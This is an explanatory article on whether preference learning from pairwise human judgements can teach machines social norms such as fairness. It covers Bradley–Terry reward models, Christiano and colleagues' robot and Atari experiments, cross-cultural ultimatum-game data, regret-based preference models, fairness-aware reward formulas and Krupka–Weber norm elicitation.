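# Learning Social Norms Such as Fairness from Pairwise Human Judgements

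## Why fairness is harder to learn from comparisons than a backflip

Learning from pairwise comparisons is a way to train machines for tasks whose goal nobody can write down exactly. People choose the better of two behaviours or outcomes. Engineers fit a scoring function to many of these choices, then train the machine to earn a high score. This works for simulated robots and video games, and developers of language models use it too. It is much less clear whether the method can teach a social norm such as fairness, because communities differ over what fairness requires, and a single community may apply it differently in different situations.

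A *rater* is a person who judges behaviour or outcomes to produce training data. A *pairwise comparison* is a judgement of which of two options is better, or that they are equal. A *reward model* is a learned function that scores behaviour, which engineers fit to the raters' judgements. A *policy* is the rule by which the trained system chooses its actions. Training changes the policy to raise its score, so whatever the reward model learns from the raters, including their mistakes, can affect how the system behaves.

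The backflip example comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), in which researchers trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to flip over backwards, land upright and repeat. A rater watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and could say that one was better, that they were equally good, or that they could not be compared. Hopper learned the backflip from about 900 answers, which took less than an hour to give. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), an account of the same project, reports that the researchers also spent two hours writing a scoring rule for the backflip by hand, and that the resulting flip looked less elegant. Comparisons best suit tasks that, like the backflip, are easy to recognise but awkward to define.

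The researchers answered the backflip questions themselves, so the experiment does not measure how far raters agree about backflips. But raters would probably have little to disagree about, since they can see whether the robot goes over and lands on its foot.

A rater judging fairness might compare two ways of dividing ten dollars between strangers instead of two clips. In one, each person gets five dollars. In the other, the person who happened to receive the money keeps seven and gives the other three. These options are easier to take in than clips of a backflip, because there is no misleading camera angle or fast movement to miss. But two careful raters may disagree about which division is fairer, even after an hour's thought.

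### From answers to scores

To turn choices into scores, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each option has a score, r, and that the chance of a rater preferring option A to option B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

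If A and B have equal scores, the chance that A is preferred is 50%. If A scores 1 point more than B, then e to the power of −1 is about 0.37, and the chance is 1/1.37, or 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Chess ratings use the same idea, with the difference between two players' ratings determining the chance that one beats the other. A video clip's score is the sum of the scores of its moments. The scale has no natural zero, since adding 100 to every score would not change any prediction.

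To fit the scores to the raters' answers, the engineers assign each answer a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the current scores give it. They then adjust the scores to minimise the total penalty. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the penalty is 0.31 for an answer in favour of A and 1.31 for an answer in favour of B, so surprising answers change the scores more than expected ones. An answer of "equally good" counts half for each side, and Christiano and colleagues dropped pairs that the rater could not compare.

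Suppose that 73 out of 100 raters prefer the equal split of the ten dollars. The best-fitting reward gap is then about 1. All 100 raters could lean slightly towards equality, each choosing it about three times in four, or 73 could choose it every time and the other 27 never. The fitted gap is the same in both cases because the data contain only the choices. This hardly matters for a backflip, but for fairness it means that 27 people with a firm and different standard affect the reward model only by making the gap somewhat smaller.

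### What people offer one another

A *social norm* is a standard of behaviour that members of a community expect of one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* similarly defines norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden, and adds that social sanctions help to keep them in place. Researchers separate *descriptive norms*, which concern what people in a community usually do, from *injunctive norms*, which concern what they think people ought to do. The two often coincide, but a machine that learned one instead of the other could make serious mistakes.

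Economists have studied fairness with the ultimatum game since 1982, as *Fairness in the multi-proposer-multi-responder ultimatum game* (2025) recounts. One player, the proposer, offers the other, the responder, part of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, she receives the offer and the proposer keeps the rest; if she refuses, both get nothing. When students play, their most common offer is half, their average offer is between 40% and 45%, and they refuse offers of 20% about half the time. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, and a proposer who knew this would offer the smallest amount possible.

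For years, the student results looked much the same from Pittsburgh to Tokyo. To test whether people everywhere share one idea of a fair split, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective*, took the game to 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and small farmers. The players were anonymous to each other, played once, and divided a sum worth at least a day's local wages. Across the societies, average offers ranged from 26% to 58%, and the most common offer from 15% to 50%. Some of the groups appear below, with figures from the study's summary table that sometimes differ by a point from its text.

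| Society | Average offer | Most common offer | Rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quichua (Ecuador) | 25% | 25% | 0 of 14 |
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 15% | 1 of 21 |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 33% | 20% | 13 of 55 |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 37% | 50% | 0 of 70 |
| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | 38% | 40% | 10 of 25 |
| Achuar (Ecuador) | 43% | 50% | 2 of 15 |
| Aché (Paraguay) | 48% | 40% | 0 of 51 |
| Lamalera (Indonesia) | 57% | 50% | not comparable (the researcher substituted invented offers) |

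Refusals also varied between societies. Nearly half of the Tsimane offers were 30% or less, and nobody refused any of them. The Hadza refused 9 of the 21 offers at or below 20%. Among the Gnau and their neighbours the Au, responders refused offers of more than half about as often as offers of less than half. A reward model built to assume that a larger share always pleases the recipient would be wrong about these two groups. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001), an earlier report on the project, connects their refusals to local gift-giving, where a large unsolicited gift puts the receiver in a subordinate position and creates a debt that the giver can call in at will.

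These differences in offers may not all reflect different norms, because the game records only what people do. A proposer may offer 40% because she thinks it fair or because she fears a refusal. Henrich and colleagues found that ordinary risk aversion could not plausibly explain the high offers. Caution could explain them in several groups, where the average offer was just above the most pessimistic estimate of what a responder might refuse. In three of the societies, they also ran a dictator game, in which the recipient cannot refuse. The Orma of Kenya gave 31% on average, the Tsimane 32% and the Hadza 20%. Fear of refusal therefore cannot be the whole explanation, though this evidence comes from only three groups. Overall, the results are good evidence that communities differ in how fairly people behave, and more indirect evidence that they differ in what they consider fair.

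Differences in offers also follow community boundaries less neatly than the table suggests. The Achuar and the Quichua of one Ecuadorian settlement mix and intermarry, and the experimenter paired them at random, yet their offers differed by 18 percentage points. In Mongolia, Torguud and Kazakh herders played alike despite deep cultural and historical differences. Hadza in the largest camp offered 40% and those in the smaller camps 27%, although people move freely between camps. Group membership accounted for only about 12% of the variation in individual offers, so knowing a rater's society reveals only a little about what she is likely to consider a fair split.

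### When the right answer is local

If communities differ, it is no longer obvious what would make a rater's answer correct. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) discuss a proposal to teach machines human values by asking people many questions about what is better or worse, and list reasons why a direct answer may be wrong. The rater may be biased, lack the necessary knowledge, or not have the time and mental capacity to work out the answer. More information and longer thought would in principle help with all of these problems. The remaining reason is that correctness "may be local". The right answer to a question that involves a community may depend on that community's own practices and institutions, and so may differ from one community to another.

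Their example is the trust game. *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995) introduced it as an investment game. An investor and a trustee each start with ten dollars. The investor sends the trustee any part of her ten, and the experimenter triples it. The trustee then decides how much of the tripled sum to send back, and he may keep all of it.

Irving and Askell imagine a community in which a trustee should return at least half of the money. An outsider could learn this norm by asking people who had played an earlier round how much the trustee *should* return, which measures the injunctive norm. Asking them how much most trustees *do* return would measure the descriptive norm instead. Suppose people in some community think a trustee who receives 30 dollars should give back 15, but the average trustee gives back 10. A machine trained on answers to the second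 question would learn to keep five dollars that the community thinks belong to the investor.

Such a gap is realistic. Ashraf and colleagues (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, cite a survey of trust experiments in which investors typically got back about what they had sent, or a third of the tripled sum. Yet most participants in a study by Muldoon, Bicchieri and Xiao, *Trustworthiness is a social norm, but trusting is not*, believed that most people would punish a trustee who returned nothing. Returning money is thus something people expect of each other, even where the average trustee leaves the investor no better off. Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants and found that the share trustees returned depended significantly on how much the experimenter multiplied the money. A descriptive norm measured under one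 set of rules may therefore not hold under another.

The trust-game example is a thought experiment, and it leaves open whose judgements to use. Former investors have an interest in a high answer and former trustees in a low one. Somebody also has to decide which community's former players to ask, and the Achuar and Quichua results suggest that a village or a region can be the wrong unit. Irving and Askell offer no rule for combining communities, because they mostly discuss the values of a single person, which they consider hard enough already. They expect disagreements between individuals and between cultures to remain even after ideal reflection. In those cases, they suggest that a machine choose an action that is reasonable whichever side is right, or hold back and leave the matter to further human deliberation. Holding back seems sensible before a decision that might be catastrophic,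 but it helps less with dividing money, because leaving the sum undivided gives both people nothing, as a refusal does in the ultimatum game.

### Three reasons why raters disagree

When two raters give opposite answers to the same comparison, at least three different things may have happened.

One of the raters may have made an error, such as pressing the wrong key, looking away, or misjudging what she saw. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. Under that assumption, even a far better option wins at most 95% of its comparisons, because half of the random answers go against it. They also found that human answers on Atari games were often no more useful than a smaller number of perfectly consistent simulated answers. They named human error and inconsistency between contractors working on the same run as possible reasons. Such errors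 matter less as answers accumulate, provided that they are random and not a bias that many raters share.

The raters may instead hold different norms. Two raters may understand the division in the same way and make no mistakes, but one thinks that whoever receives the money may keep most of it and the other thinks that strangers should share equally. More answers will show more precisely what proportion of the raters holds each norm, but they will not resolve the disagreement. That proportion also depends on whom the researchers recruited.

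Raters who share a norm may also disagree because they read the situation differently. Suppose both believe that people may keep what they earn but should split a windfall. If one takes the ten dollars for wages and the other for a lucky find, they will disagree about the seven–three split. Experiments with students show how much the reading of a situation can matter. When a trivia contest decides who gets to be the proposer, proposers offer less and responders accept less. In the public goods game, players pay into a common pot, which the experimenter enlarges and divides equally among them. Students contributed significantly less when the game was presented as a joint investment than as a contribution to a social event, although the payoffs were identical.

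The Orma were the clearest example in the fieldwork of players interpreting a game through a familiar custom. They recognised the public goods game at once as a *harambee*, the local custom of collecting contributions for a school or a road, and called it "the harambee game". Richer households are expected to give more to a harambee, and richer Orma did give more in the game. In the ultimatum game, which they did not associate with a harambee, wealth made no difference to offers. Henrich and colleagues suggest that players facing an unfamiliar game look for a familiar situation it resembles and act as they would there. They think general dispositions probably also play a part, to a degree that varies between societies. A difference in average offers may therefore reflect both different norms and different interpretations of the game.

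Error, differences in reading and differences in norms need different remedies. Putting the same question to the same rater twice can expose error, and collecting more answers reduces its effect. A fuller description of where the money came from may remove a difference in reading. None of these steps resolves a difference in norms, because someone still has to decide whose standard applies. Developers have often not drawn this distinction. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, reviewed 95 papers on training language models with human feedback and found that current practice often assumes that people's preferences and values are stable, universal and objective. Many of the papers aimed at "high-quality" text without much discussion of whether people agree on what that is. Almost all relied on crowdworkers for their judgements, and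 in at least 13 the researchers themselves did tasks such as writing examples or evaluating the results.

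## From comparisons to behaviour in robots and games

Christiano and colleagues fitted the reward model and trained the policy in a loop, so that raters kept judging new behaviour. The loop works well for many robot tasks, but its usual sum of rewards cannot express even a simple rule of equal shares.

### The training loop

At the start, an untrained policy moves the robot or plays the game more or less at random. Software cuts this behaviour into clips, shows pairs of them to a rater, and fits the reward model, a neural network, to the rater's answers. A reinforcement learning algorithm then changes the policy by trial and error to collect more of the predicted reward. The next clips come from the changed policy's behaviour. These steps run at the same time, so the robot practises while the rater is still answering.

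The network reads what the robot observes at one moment and the action it takes, and returns that moment's score. To fit the network, the software minimises the total penalty described earlier, whose technical name is the *cross-entropy loss*:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{(\sigma^1,\,\sigma^2)} \left[\mu_1 \log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + \mu_2 \log P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1)\right]$$

Here σ¹ and σ² are the two clips, and P is the Bradley–Terry probability computed from their summed scores. The numbers μ₁ and μ₂ record the rater's answer. They are 1 and 0 if she prefers the first clip, and one half each for a tie. She never says which moment she liked, so the network can learn this only over many pairs, when moments of a certain kind recur in the preferred clips.

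The researchers usually trained three networks on different random samples of the answers and used the average of their scores as the reward. To decide which clips to show, the software drew about ten times as many candidate pairs as the rater would see and kept those on which the three networks' predictions differed most. In some tasks, choosing pairs at random worked better. This procedure also does not seek out questions that divide people. If half of the raters firmly prefer one division of money and half prefer the other, all three networks can agree on a prediction of 50%.

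### Seven hundred answers for a robot, 5,500 for a game

The main experiments used eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Each has a known scoring rule, which the researchers hid from the learning system and used afterwards to measure its performance. Human raters answered 700 comparisons for each robot task and 5,500 for each game. Most of the raters were contractors, who read a description of one or two sentences and then took three to five seconds per answer. Each task therefore took between half an hour and five hours of their time. At the American minimum wage, the answers for one Atari game would have cost about $36, compared with $25 for the computing.

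Simulated robots trained on 700 human answers did nearly as well as those trained on the true scoring rule. The games were harder. In Qbert, the system trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, training on human answers produced a better player than the same kind of training on the game's own score. Overtaking is hard to discover by chance, and the raters gave credit for any progress towards it.

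Human answers also worked better than simulated ones on Ant, a four-legged robot, even though the simulated answers followed the true scoring rule perfectly. This is probably because the researchers had told the contractors to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, so part of the standard came from the instructions. If researchers told raters what counts as fair, the results would similarly reflect, in part, the researchers' norm.

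When the researchers collected all the answers at the start of training instead of throughout it, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless volleys. A reward model for fairness could fail in the same way whenever the policy divided things in a way no rater had seen. New clips help only if the policy's behaviour varies. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) points out that a policy exploring at random may give raters little worth comparing, so it adds recordings of expert play.

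### Preference learning on real robots

By 2026, researchers were training real robot arms from comparisons, and some were asking raters to compare behaviours on separate criteria rather than overall. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) let raters name their own criteria, such as speed or carefulness, and judge each pair of recordings on each one. When a robot moves toast to a plate, one attempt may use the gripper's fingers, which is unhygienic, while another uses the spatula but drops the toast. A rater may be unsure which is better overall but can easily say which is cleaner.

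For the toast task, 295 pairs of recordings yielded 1,477 judgements under 41 labels. Across four tasks on a real arm, the method scored an average of 38 percentage points higher than the next-best method, with 20 trials per method. Its reward model takes the whole history of a recording as input, whereas the 2017 robot model took one moment at a time, and this difference matters when a robot has to share things out.

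Human answers are still expensive to collect, so much recent work tries to use fewer of them. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) starts from engineers' existing knowledge of a task and corrects it with human feedback. Other systems treat a person's decision to take over from the robot as a sign of her preferences. One of these, described in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), raised average success by 24.5% on five real-robot tasks.

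In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) went further and produced their comparisons without additional human labelling. They trained one reward model on more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot. Their software ranks, for example, a successful demonstration above a failed attempt, and a video running forwards above a version that partly rewinds. This works because the ranking follows from facts about the recording. Software cannot rank two divisions of parcels by fairness in this way until somebody has decided which division is fair.

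### Judging the decision instead of the sum

Christiano and colleagues' formula assumes that raters tend to prefer the clip with the higher total reward. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give an example in which this seems wrong. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet. In the other, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. The scrape lowers the second clip's reward, while the first clip ends before the crash can lower its own, so the first has the higher total, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

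Knox and colleagues propose that raters respond to *regret*, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible decisions. Let V\*(s) be the total reward that a perfect policy would collect from situation s onwards, and let R(σ) be the clip's own total. When actions have predictable results, regret is:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left[R(\sigma) + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right]$$

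Suppose a robot loses one point for every step until it reaches a goal five steps away, so V\* at the start is −5. If it takes two steps towards the goal, it loses 2 points and has three steps to go, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. If it takes two steps in the wrong direction, it also loses 2 points but has seven steps to go, so the regret is 4. Under the summed-reward model, a rater is equally likely to choose either clip. If the Bradley–Terry formula uses regret instead, she picks the robot heading for the goal 98% of the time. When outcomes depend partly on chance, a more general version judges actions by their expected results, so a bad bet still counts as a bad decision even if it wins.

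Summed rewards can also leave the goal undetermined. If engineers add 2 points to every step in this example, comparisons between clips of equal length stay the same. But each step now earns a point instead of losing one, so the best policy is to wander forever. Christiano and colleagues' experiments avoided this problem because every episode had a fixed length. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited answers generated by regret always identify a reward function whose best policies are the right ones, while answers generated by summed reward sometimes do not.

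To see which model describes people better, the researchers recruited raters online to judge a delivery van moving around a ten-by-ten grid. The van spent money on roads, earned it from coins, gained $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep. The final data had 1,812 answers from 50 people. On answers held back for testing, the average penalty was 0.69 for pure guessing, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret. These figures correspond to giving the rater's actual choice a typical probability of 50%, 54% and 57%. Regret therefore predicted better, though neither model predicted individual answers well. Regret also produced near-perfect driving more often when trained on roughly 20 to 90 answers, while both models always produced it with about 180 or more.

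The raters in this experiment first learned how much everything was worth, and the researchers excluded those who did badly on a comprehension test or chose to hit sheep. The results therefore show how people judge behaviour against a standard they have been taught, whereas with fairness people disagree about the standard itself. Knox and colleagues call it a "convenient-but-flawed assumption" to treat different people's preferences as if they could simply be combined.

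### Two parcels, two people

Suppose that a robot has two identical parcels and hands each of them to person A or person B. Write AB for giving the first to A and the second to B. A rater who thinks that each person should get one prefers AB to AA, and also prefers AB to BB. Now let the reward for handing over a parcel depend only on who receives it. If totals are sums, her preferences imply:

$$AB \succ AA: \quad r(A) + r(B) > r(A) + r(A) \;\Rightarrow\; r(B) > r(A)$$

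$$AB \succ BB: \quad r(A) + r(B) > r(B) + r(B) \;\Rightarrow\; r(A) > r(B)$$

Both cannot be true, so no fixed reward per parcel fits a perfectly consistent rater with a very ordinary idea of fairness.

Software will still fit the closest reward model it can, and that model may train the robot to do what raters rejected. For example, if raters compare AB with AA 73 times and AB with BB 27 times, and choose AB every time, the best-fitting reward for serving B is about 1 point higher than the reward for serving A. A policy trained on these rewards gives both parcels to B, even though every rater who was asked about that outcome rejected it. If the loop continues, raters will reject BB in new clips too, and their answers will pull the two rewards together. Once the rewards are equal, AA, AB and BB all earn the same total, so the rewards don't favour sharing.

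Switching to regret does not help. All the sequences begin in the same situation and end with both parcels gone, so the V\* terms cancel and only the sums of rewards remain. Separate rewards for the first and second parcel would fit this rater's preference for AB over AA and BB, by favouring A for the first parcel and B for the second. They could not fit her judgements if she also preferred BA to AA and BB, as she reasonably might.

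The contradiction arises only if the reward model's input doesn't show who already has a parcel. The current camera image may be enough while A stays in view holding hers, but not once she takes it indoors. Christiano and colleagues' Atari model used the four most recent observations as input, and they noted that a reward model could use the entire sequence instead. Raters need enough context too, because in a clip of one or two seconds they might see B receive a parcel without knowing whether A had received one earlier.

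### Recording who has been served

One remedy is to include a record of past deliveries in the situation given to the reward model. A parcel could then earn 1 point if its recipient has none yet and 0 if she already has one. AB and BA would each total 2, while AA and BB would each total 1, which removes the contradiction.

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, develop this idea for decisions that affect several people over time. In one of their examples, two countries each receive 40,000 vaccine doses over four months. Under one plan, country A gets 20,000 a month for two months, and then country B does. Under the other, each gets 10,000 every month. The first plan leaves B without vaccine for the first two months, so whether it is fair depends on when someone compares the countries' totals.

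They also worked out when a memory of fixed size is enough. A limited number of values must be able to describe how well everyone has fared, and it must be possible to update them after each action without going back over the whole past. Counts of parcels that could grow for ever do not qualify, although they cause no difficulty in a short task. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) keeps the memory bounded by letting old benefits fade. This makes computation easier, but it also builds in a judgement about fairness, because people may disagree about whether someone who did well last year should still wait her turn.

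In Alamdari and colleagues' main simulation, a shop bakes one doughnut at a time for five customers, who are not always at the counter. One learning system stored how many doughnuts each customer had received. After each real step, it also calculated what would have happened if the counts had been different, and trained on those imagined cases. It scored higher than the other learning systems, which had various kinds of memory. No raters took part, and the researchers chose the measure of fairness themselves, but a reward model fitted to comparisons could use similar counts.

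A record of this kind does not commit the designers to equal shares, because with enough suitable answers the reward model could learn to rank AA, AB, BA and BB in any order. But the model then has more to learn. Ten parcels can be distributed among ten people in 92,378 ways, even ignoring the order of delivery. A neural network can generalise from one case to similar ones, but raters would have to judge enough cases for the network to learn which differences matter to them.

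### Scoring each person's total

Designers can reduce the number of answers needed by building in a formula for combining what different people receive. A weighted sum does not work because it leads back to the two-parcel contradiction. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) likewise note in *FairDICE* that weighted sums cannot capture aims such as making the worst-off person as well off as possible.

Siddique, Sinha and Cao (2023), in *Fairness in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, put a formula of this kind inside the reward model. Their network returns a separate reward for each person or objective. The software adds up each one's rewards over the clip and combines the totals with the *generalised Gini welfare function*:

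$$\phi_w(u) = w_1 u_{(1)} + w_2 u_{(2)} + \dots + w_K u_{(K)}, \qquad w_1 > w_2 > \dots > w_K > 0$$

Here u₍₁₎ is the smallest total, u₍₂₎ the next smallest, and so on. The largest weight therefore always goes to whoever has least. The weights in their experiments were 1, ½, ¼ and so on, each half the one before. If a parcel is worth 1 to whoever receives it, AB gives totals of 1 and 1 and scores 1 + ½ = 1.5. AA and BB each give totals of 0 and 2 and score 0 + 1 = 1. From this gap of half a point, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that a rater will choose AB over AA 62% of the time.

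Siddique and colleagues tested the method on three simulated problems: protecting both sea otters and the abalones they eat; collecting gold, gems and stones in balanced amounts; and controlling traffic lights so that cars from all four directions had reasonable waits. In each, the method achieved a higher welfare score and more even results than ordinary preference learning or a standard algorithm without preferences. At the junction, total waiting time rose slightly because the lights gave more time to roads with fewer cars. The evenness of the results is more informative than the welfare score, which the method is designed to maximise.

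The designers chose the fairness rule in these experiments, including its weights, and simulated raters supplied the answers. The later journal version, *Learning Fair Policies in Multi-Objective Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Sinha and Cao, 2026), made the simulated raters short-sighted and error-prone but still used no people. The experiments therefore show that preference learning can train a machine to follow a given fairness rule, but not that a machine can discover which rule its raters hold.

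The rule also rests on assumptions that raters might reject. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives three conditions behind it. A fair solution must waste nothing and treat people with identical characteristics alike, and a transfer from a better-off to a worse-off person must count as an improvement. Someone who accepts all three still has to choose the weights. The result depends almost entirely on the worst-off person if nearly all the weight goes to the smallest total, and the rule comes close to a simple sum if the weights are almost equal. *LEMUR* (2026), which learns a range of compromises between simulated teachers with conflicting aims, uses the Gini function only to measure its results and leaves the question of which compromise is fair to later work.

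A rater's norm may differ from the built-in one. Suppose she prefers BB to AB and AB to AA because B paid for both parcels. Siddique and colleagues' formula can fit her answers by making a parcel worth 1 to B and 0.2 to A, which gives BB a score of 1, AB 0.7 and AA 0.2. The ranking is right, but the fitted values imply that A benefits little from parcels, whereas the rater meant that A had no claim to these two. If A pays for the next delivery, the robot may still favour B.

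Another difficulty is that the reward model applies the formula to the totals in a single clip, while the policy's training objective applies it to the totals each person can expect. Consider a robot that tosses a coin and gives both parcels to the winner. Each person can expect one parcel, so the training objective gives the robot 1.5, the same score as a robot that always shares. Yet every clip shows AA or BB, which the reward model scores at 1. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defends using expected totals, on the grounds that averaging the welfare of separate outcomes cannot guarantee fair treatment. Some raters might accept a coin toss as fair while others insist on sharing, but someone watching a single clip of AA cannot tell whether A won a toss or the robot always favours her.

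## What raters are asked, and what their answers measure

A rater's choice is hard to interpret without knowing which question she was answering, even if the clip showed her everything that matters. Suppose a woman has just received ten dollars and compares keeping seven with splitting the money equally. If a researcher asks which she *prefers*, she may pick the seven–three split because it leaves her two dollars better off. If he asks which is more *appropriate*, she may pick the equal split. If she has recently moved to a town where, as among the Gnau, a large gift puts the recipient in debt, and he asks which split *most people there* would call more appropriate, she may go back to seven–three. None of these answers measures what most people in the town actually *do*, which is a fourth question. Reward models fitted to answers to these four questions could recommend different divisions,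 even with the same raters and the same formula.

Smaller changes of wording can matter too. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that changed only the question raters answered about pairs of behaviours. One version steered them towards judging summed reward, another towards judging regret, and a third was neutral. When engineers fitted the model that matched the question, the steered answers produced near-optimal behaviour more often than the neutral ones. The researchers could check this result against a known goal, but no such check exists for fairness, so the wording could shape the norm that the machine learns without anyone noticing.

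### Paying people to name the norm

When asked what is appropriate, people may give their own opinion or the one that makes them look good. *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (Krupka and Weber, 2013) introduced a way to ask about the community's view instead and to pay people for getting it right. It defines a social norm as a collective perception of how appropriate each possible action is.

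In Krupka and Weber's experiments, participants read about a situation and rate every action open to the person in it as very inappropriate, somewhat inappropriate, somewhat appropriate or very appropriate. At the end, the experimenter draws one action at random and pays a bonus to anyone whose rating of it matches the most common rating in the session. The bonus was $5 in Pittsburgh and $10 in Michigan. Economists call this a coordination game, because participants gain by giving the same answer as the others but cannot consult them. Any rating can earn the bonus if enough people choose it, so participants need a clue to what others will choose, and a shared idea of proper behaviour is an obvious one. Krupka and Weber left out a neutral rating because it would have given participants another obvious way to match each other.

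The researchers tried the method on the dictator game with 199 people. In the standard version, the dictator starts with ten dollars and may give away any part of it. In the "bully" version, each player starts with five dollars, and the dictator may give or take up to five. Both versions allow the same eleven final divisions. Each participant rated only one version, and the researchers converted the ratings to scores of −1, −⅓, ⅓ and 1. The table shows the average scores for seven of the divisions.

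| Final division (dictator, recipient) | Standard version | Score | Bully version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10, $0 | give $0 | −0.80 | take $5 | −0.90 |
| $8, $2 | give $2 | −0.44 | take $3 | −0.67 |
| $7, $3 | give $3 | −0.16 | take $2 | −0.38 |
| $6, $4 | give $4 | 0.14 | take $1 | −0.09 |
| $5, $5 | give $5 | 0.87 | leave as it is | 0.93 |
| $3, $7 | give $7 | 0.42 | give $2 | 0.31 |
| $0, $10 | give $10 | 0.18 | give $5 | 0.04 |

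When the dictator reached a seven–three split by giving three dollars, 30% of raters called it appropriate, but only 18% did when he reached it by taking two. Because the final amounts are the same in both cases, a reward model that scores only those amounts cannot learn this norm. Its input must also include who had the money at the start.

Krupka and Weber then had 106 other students play the dictator in one of the two versions for real money. Raters had scored every selfish division lower in the bully version, so the researchers predicted more equal splits there. Excluding the few who gave away more than half, 17% of dictators split the money equally in the standard version and 37% did in the bully version. The researchers also predicted that dictators who kept more than half would more often leave the recipient with nothing in the bully version, because raters considered taking a little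 almost as bad as taking everything. Among these dictators, 40% left the recipient with nothing in the standard version and 52% did in the bully version.

The experiment also shows that injunctive and descriptive norms can differ widely. In the standard version, 97% of raters called the equal split appropriate and 92% called keeping everything inappropriate. Yet 16 dictators kept everything, twice as many as split the money equally.

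To measure how much the norm matters to people, Krupka and Weber assumed that the value of an action *a* to the dictator depends on his payoff in dollars, π, and on the action's appropriateness score, N:

$$u(a) = \beta\,\pi(a) + \gamma\,N(a)$$

The chance of choosing an action depends on these values as in the Bradley–Terry model, extended from two options to eleven. The best fit was β = 0.656 and γ = 1.858. In the standard version, keeping ten dollars is worth 6.56 − 1.49 = 5.07, slightly more than the equal split at 3.28 + 1.62 = 4.90. In the bully version, keeping ten dollars is worth 4.89 and the equal split 5.01. The scores run from −1 to 1, so someone would switch from a very appropriate action to a very inappropriate one for an extra 2γ/β = $5.66.

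The same calculation gave a price of $5.68 for an earlier experiment in which dictators could leave with ten dollars without the recipient learning about the game. Raters scored leaving at −0.07 and staying but giving nothing at −0.82, and average giving fell by about half when dictators had the option to leave. In a third experiment, with five dollars at stake, the price was $2.67. As Krupka and Weber acknowledge, people's concern for the norm may therefore depend on the size of the sum.

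### Objections to the matching game

Participants might coordinate on something other than a norm, such as what they would do themselves or what they expect others to do. Krupka and Weber reply that participants would then have had to expect nearly everyone to split the money equally, which is far from what dictators did. A person's role in the game might also affect their answers, including those of the former investors and trustees in Irving and Askell's trust-game example. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games: Spectators vs. Stakeholders*, collected ratings separately from dictators, recipients and uninvolved people, and found that the norms were stable across these roles. The bonus helps limit bias because a recipient who exaggerates how wrong it is to keep the money risks losing the bonus.

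The method's results also depend on whom participants try to match. Krupka, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *When in Rome*, asked students in the United States to rate tipping and punctuality, where customs differ between countries. Students born abroad gave different ratings when matching American students than when matching people from their home country. The same person can therefore report the norms of two communities, if the researcher specifies which community to match.

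An average score can hide disagreement. Of the raters who judged giving away all ten dollars, 43% called it very appropriate and 26% very inappropriate, so the average of 0.18 describes hardly anyone's answer. A bonus for matching the majority can hide disagreement even more thoroughly. Suppose that 73 of 100 people in a town think the equal split fairer, the other 27 prefer seven–three, and everyone knows this. If a researcher pays them for matching the majority in a pairwise comparison, all 100 should choose the equal split. The Bradley–Terry gap then grows without limit, and the minority, which would otherwise have narrowed it, disappears from the data. The result shows which norm prevails but not how widely people accept it. If most people privately think a custom unfair but wrongly believe that the others support it, the bonus even rewards them for calling it fair.

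### Approval as a curve

Krupka and Weber's scores cover a range of actions, not only the best one. In the standard version, they rise from −0.80 for giving nothing to 0.87 for giving half, then fall to 0.18 for giving everything. In 1966, the social scientist Jay Jackson had proposed describing norms with curves like this. His *return potential model* plots the approval or disapproval a person can expect from her group against how much of some behaviour she displays.

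The curve's peak, the *point of maximum return*, marks the behaviour the group likes best. The *potential return difference* is the total approval along the curve minus the total disapproval, and indicates whether the group relies more on praise or on blame. Across all eleven of Krupka and Weber's scores, it is +0.68 in the standard version and −0.81 in the bully version. The peak is at the equal split in both, but the norm relies mainly on approval when the dictator gives and mainly on disapproval when he takes. Jackson also distinguished a norm's *intensity*, or how strongly people feel about it, from its *crystallisation*, or how much they agree.

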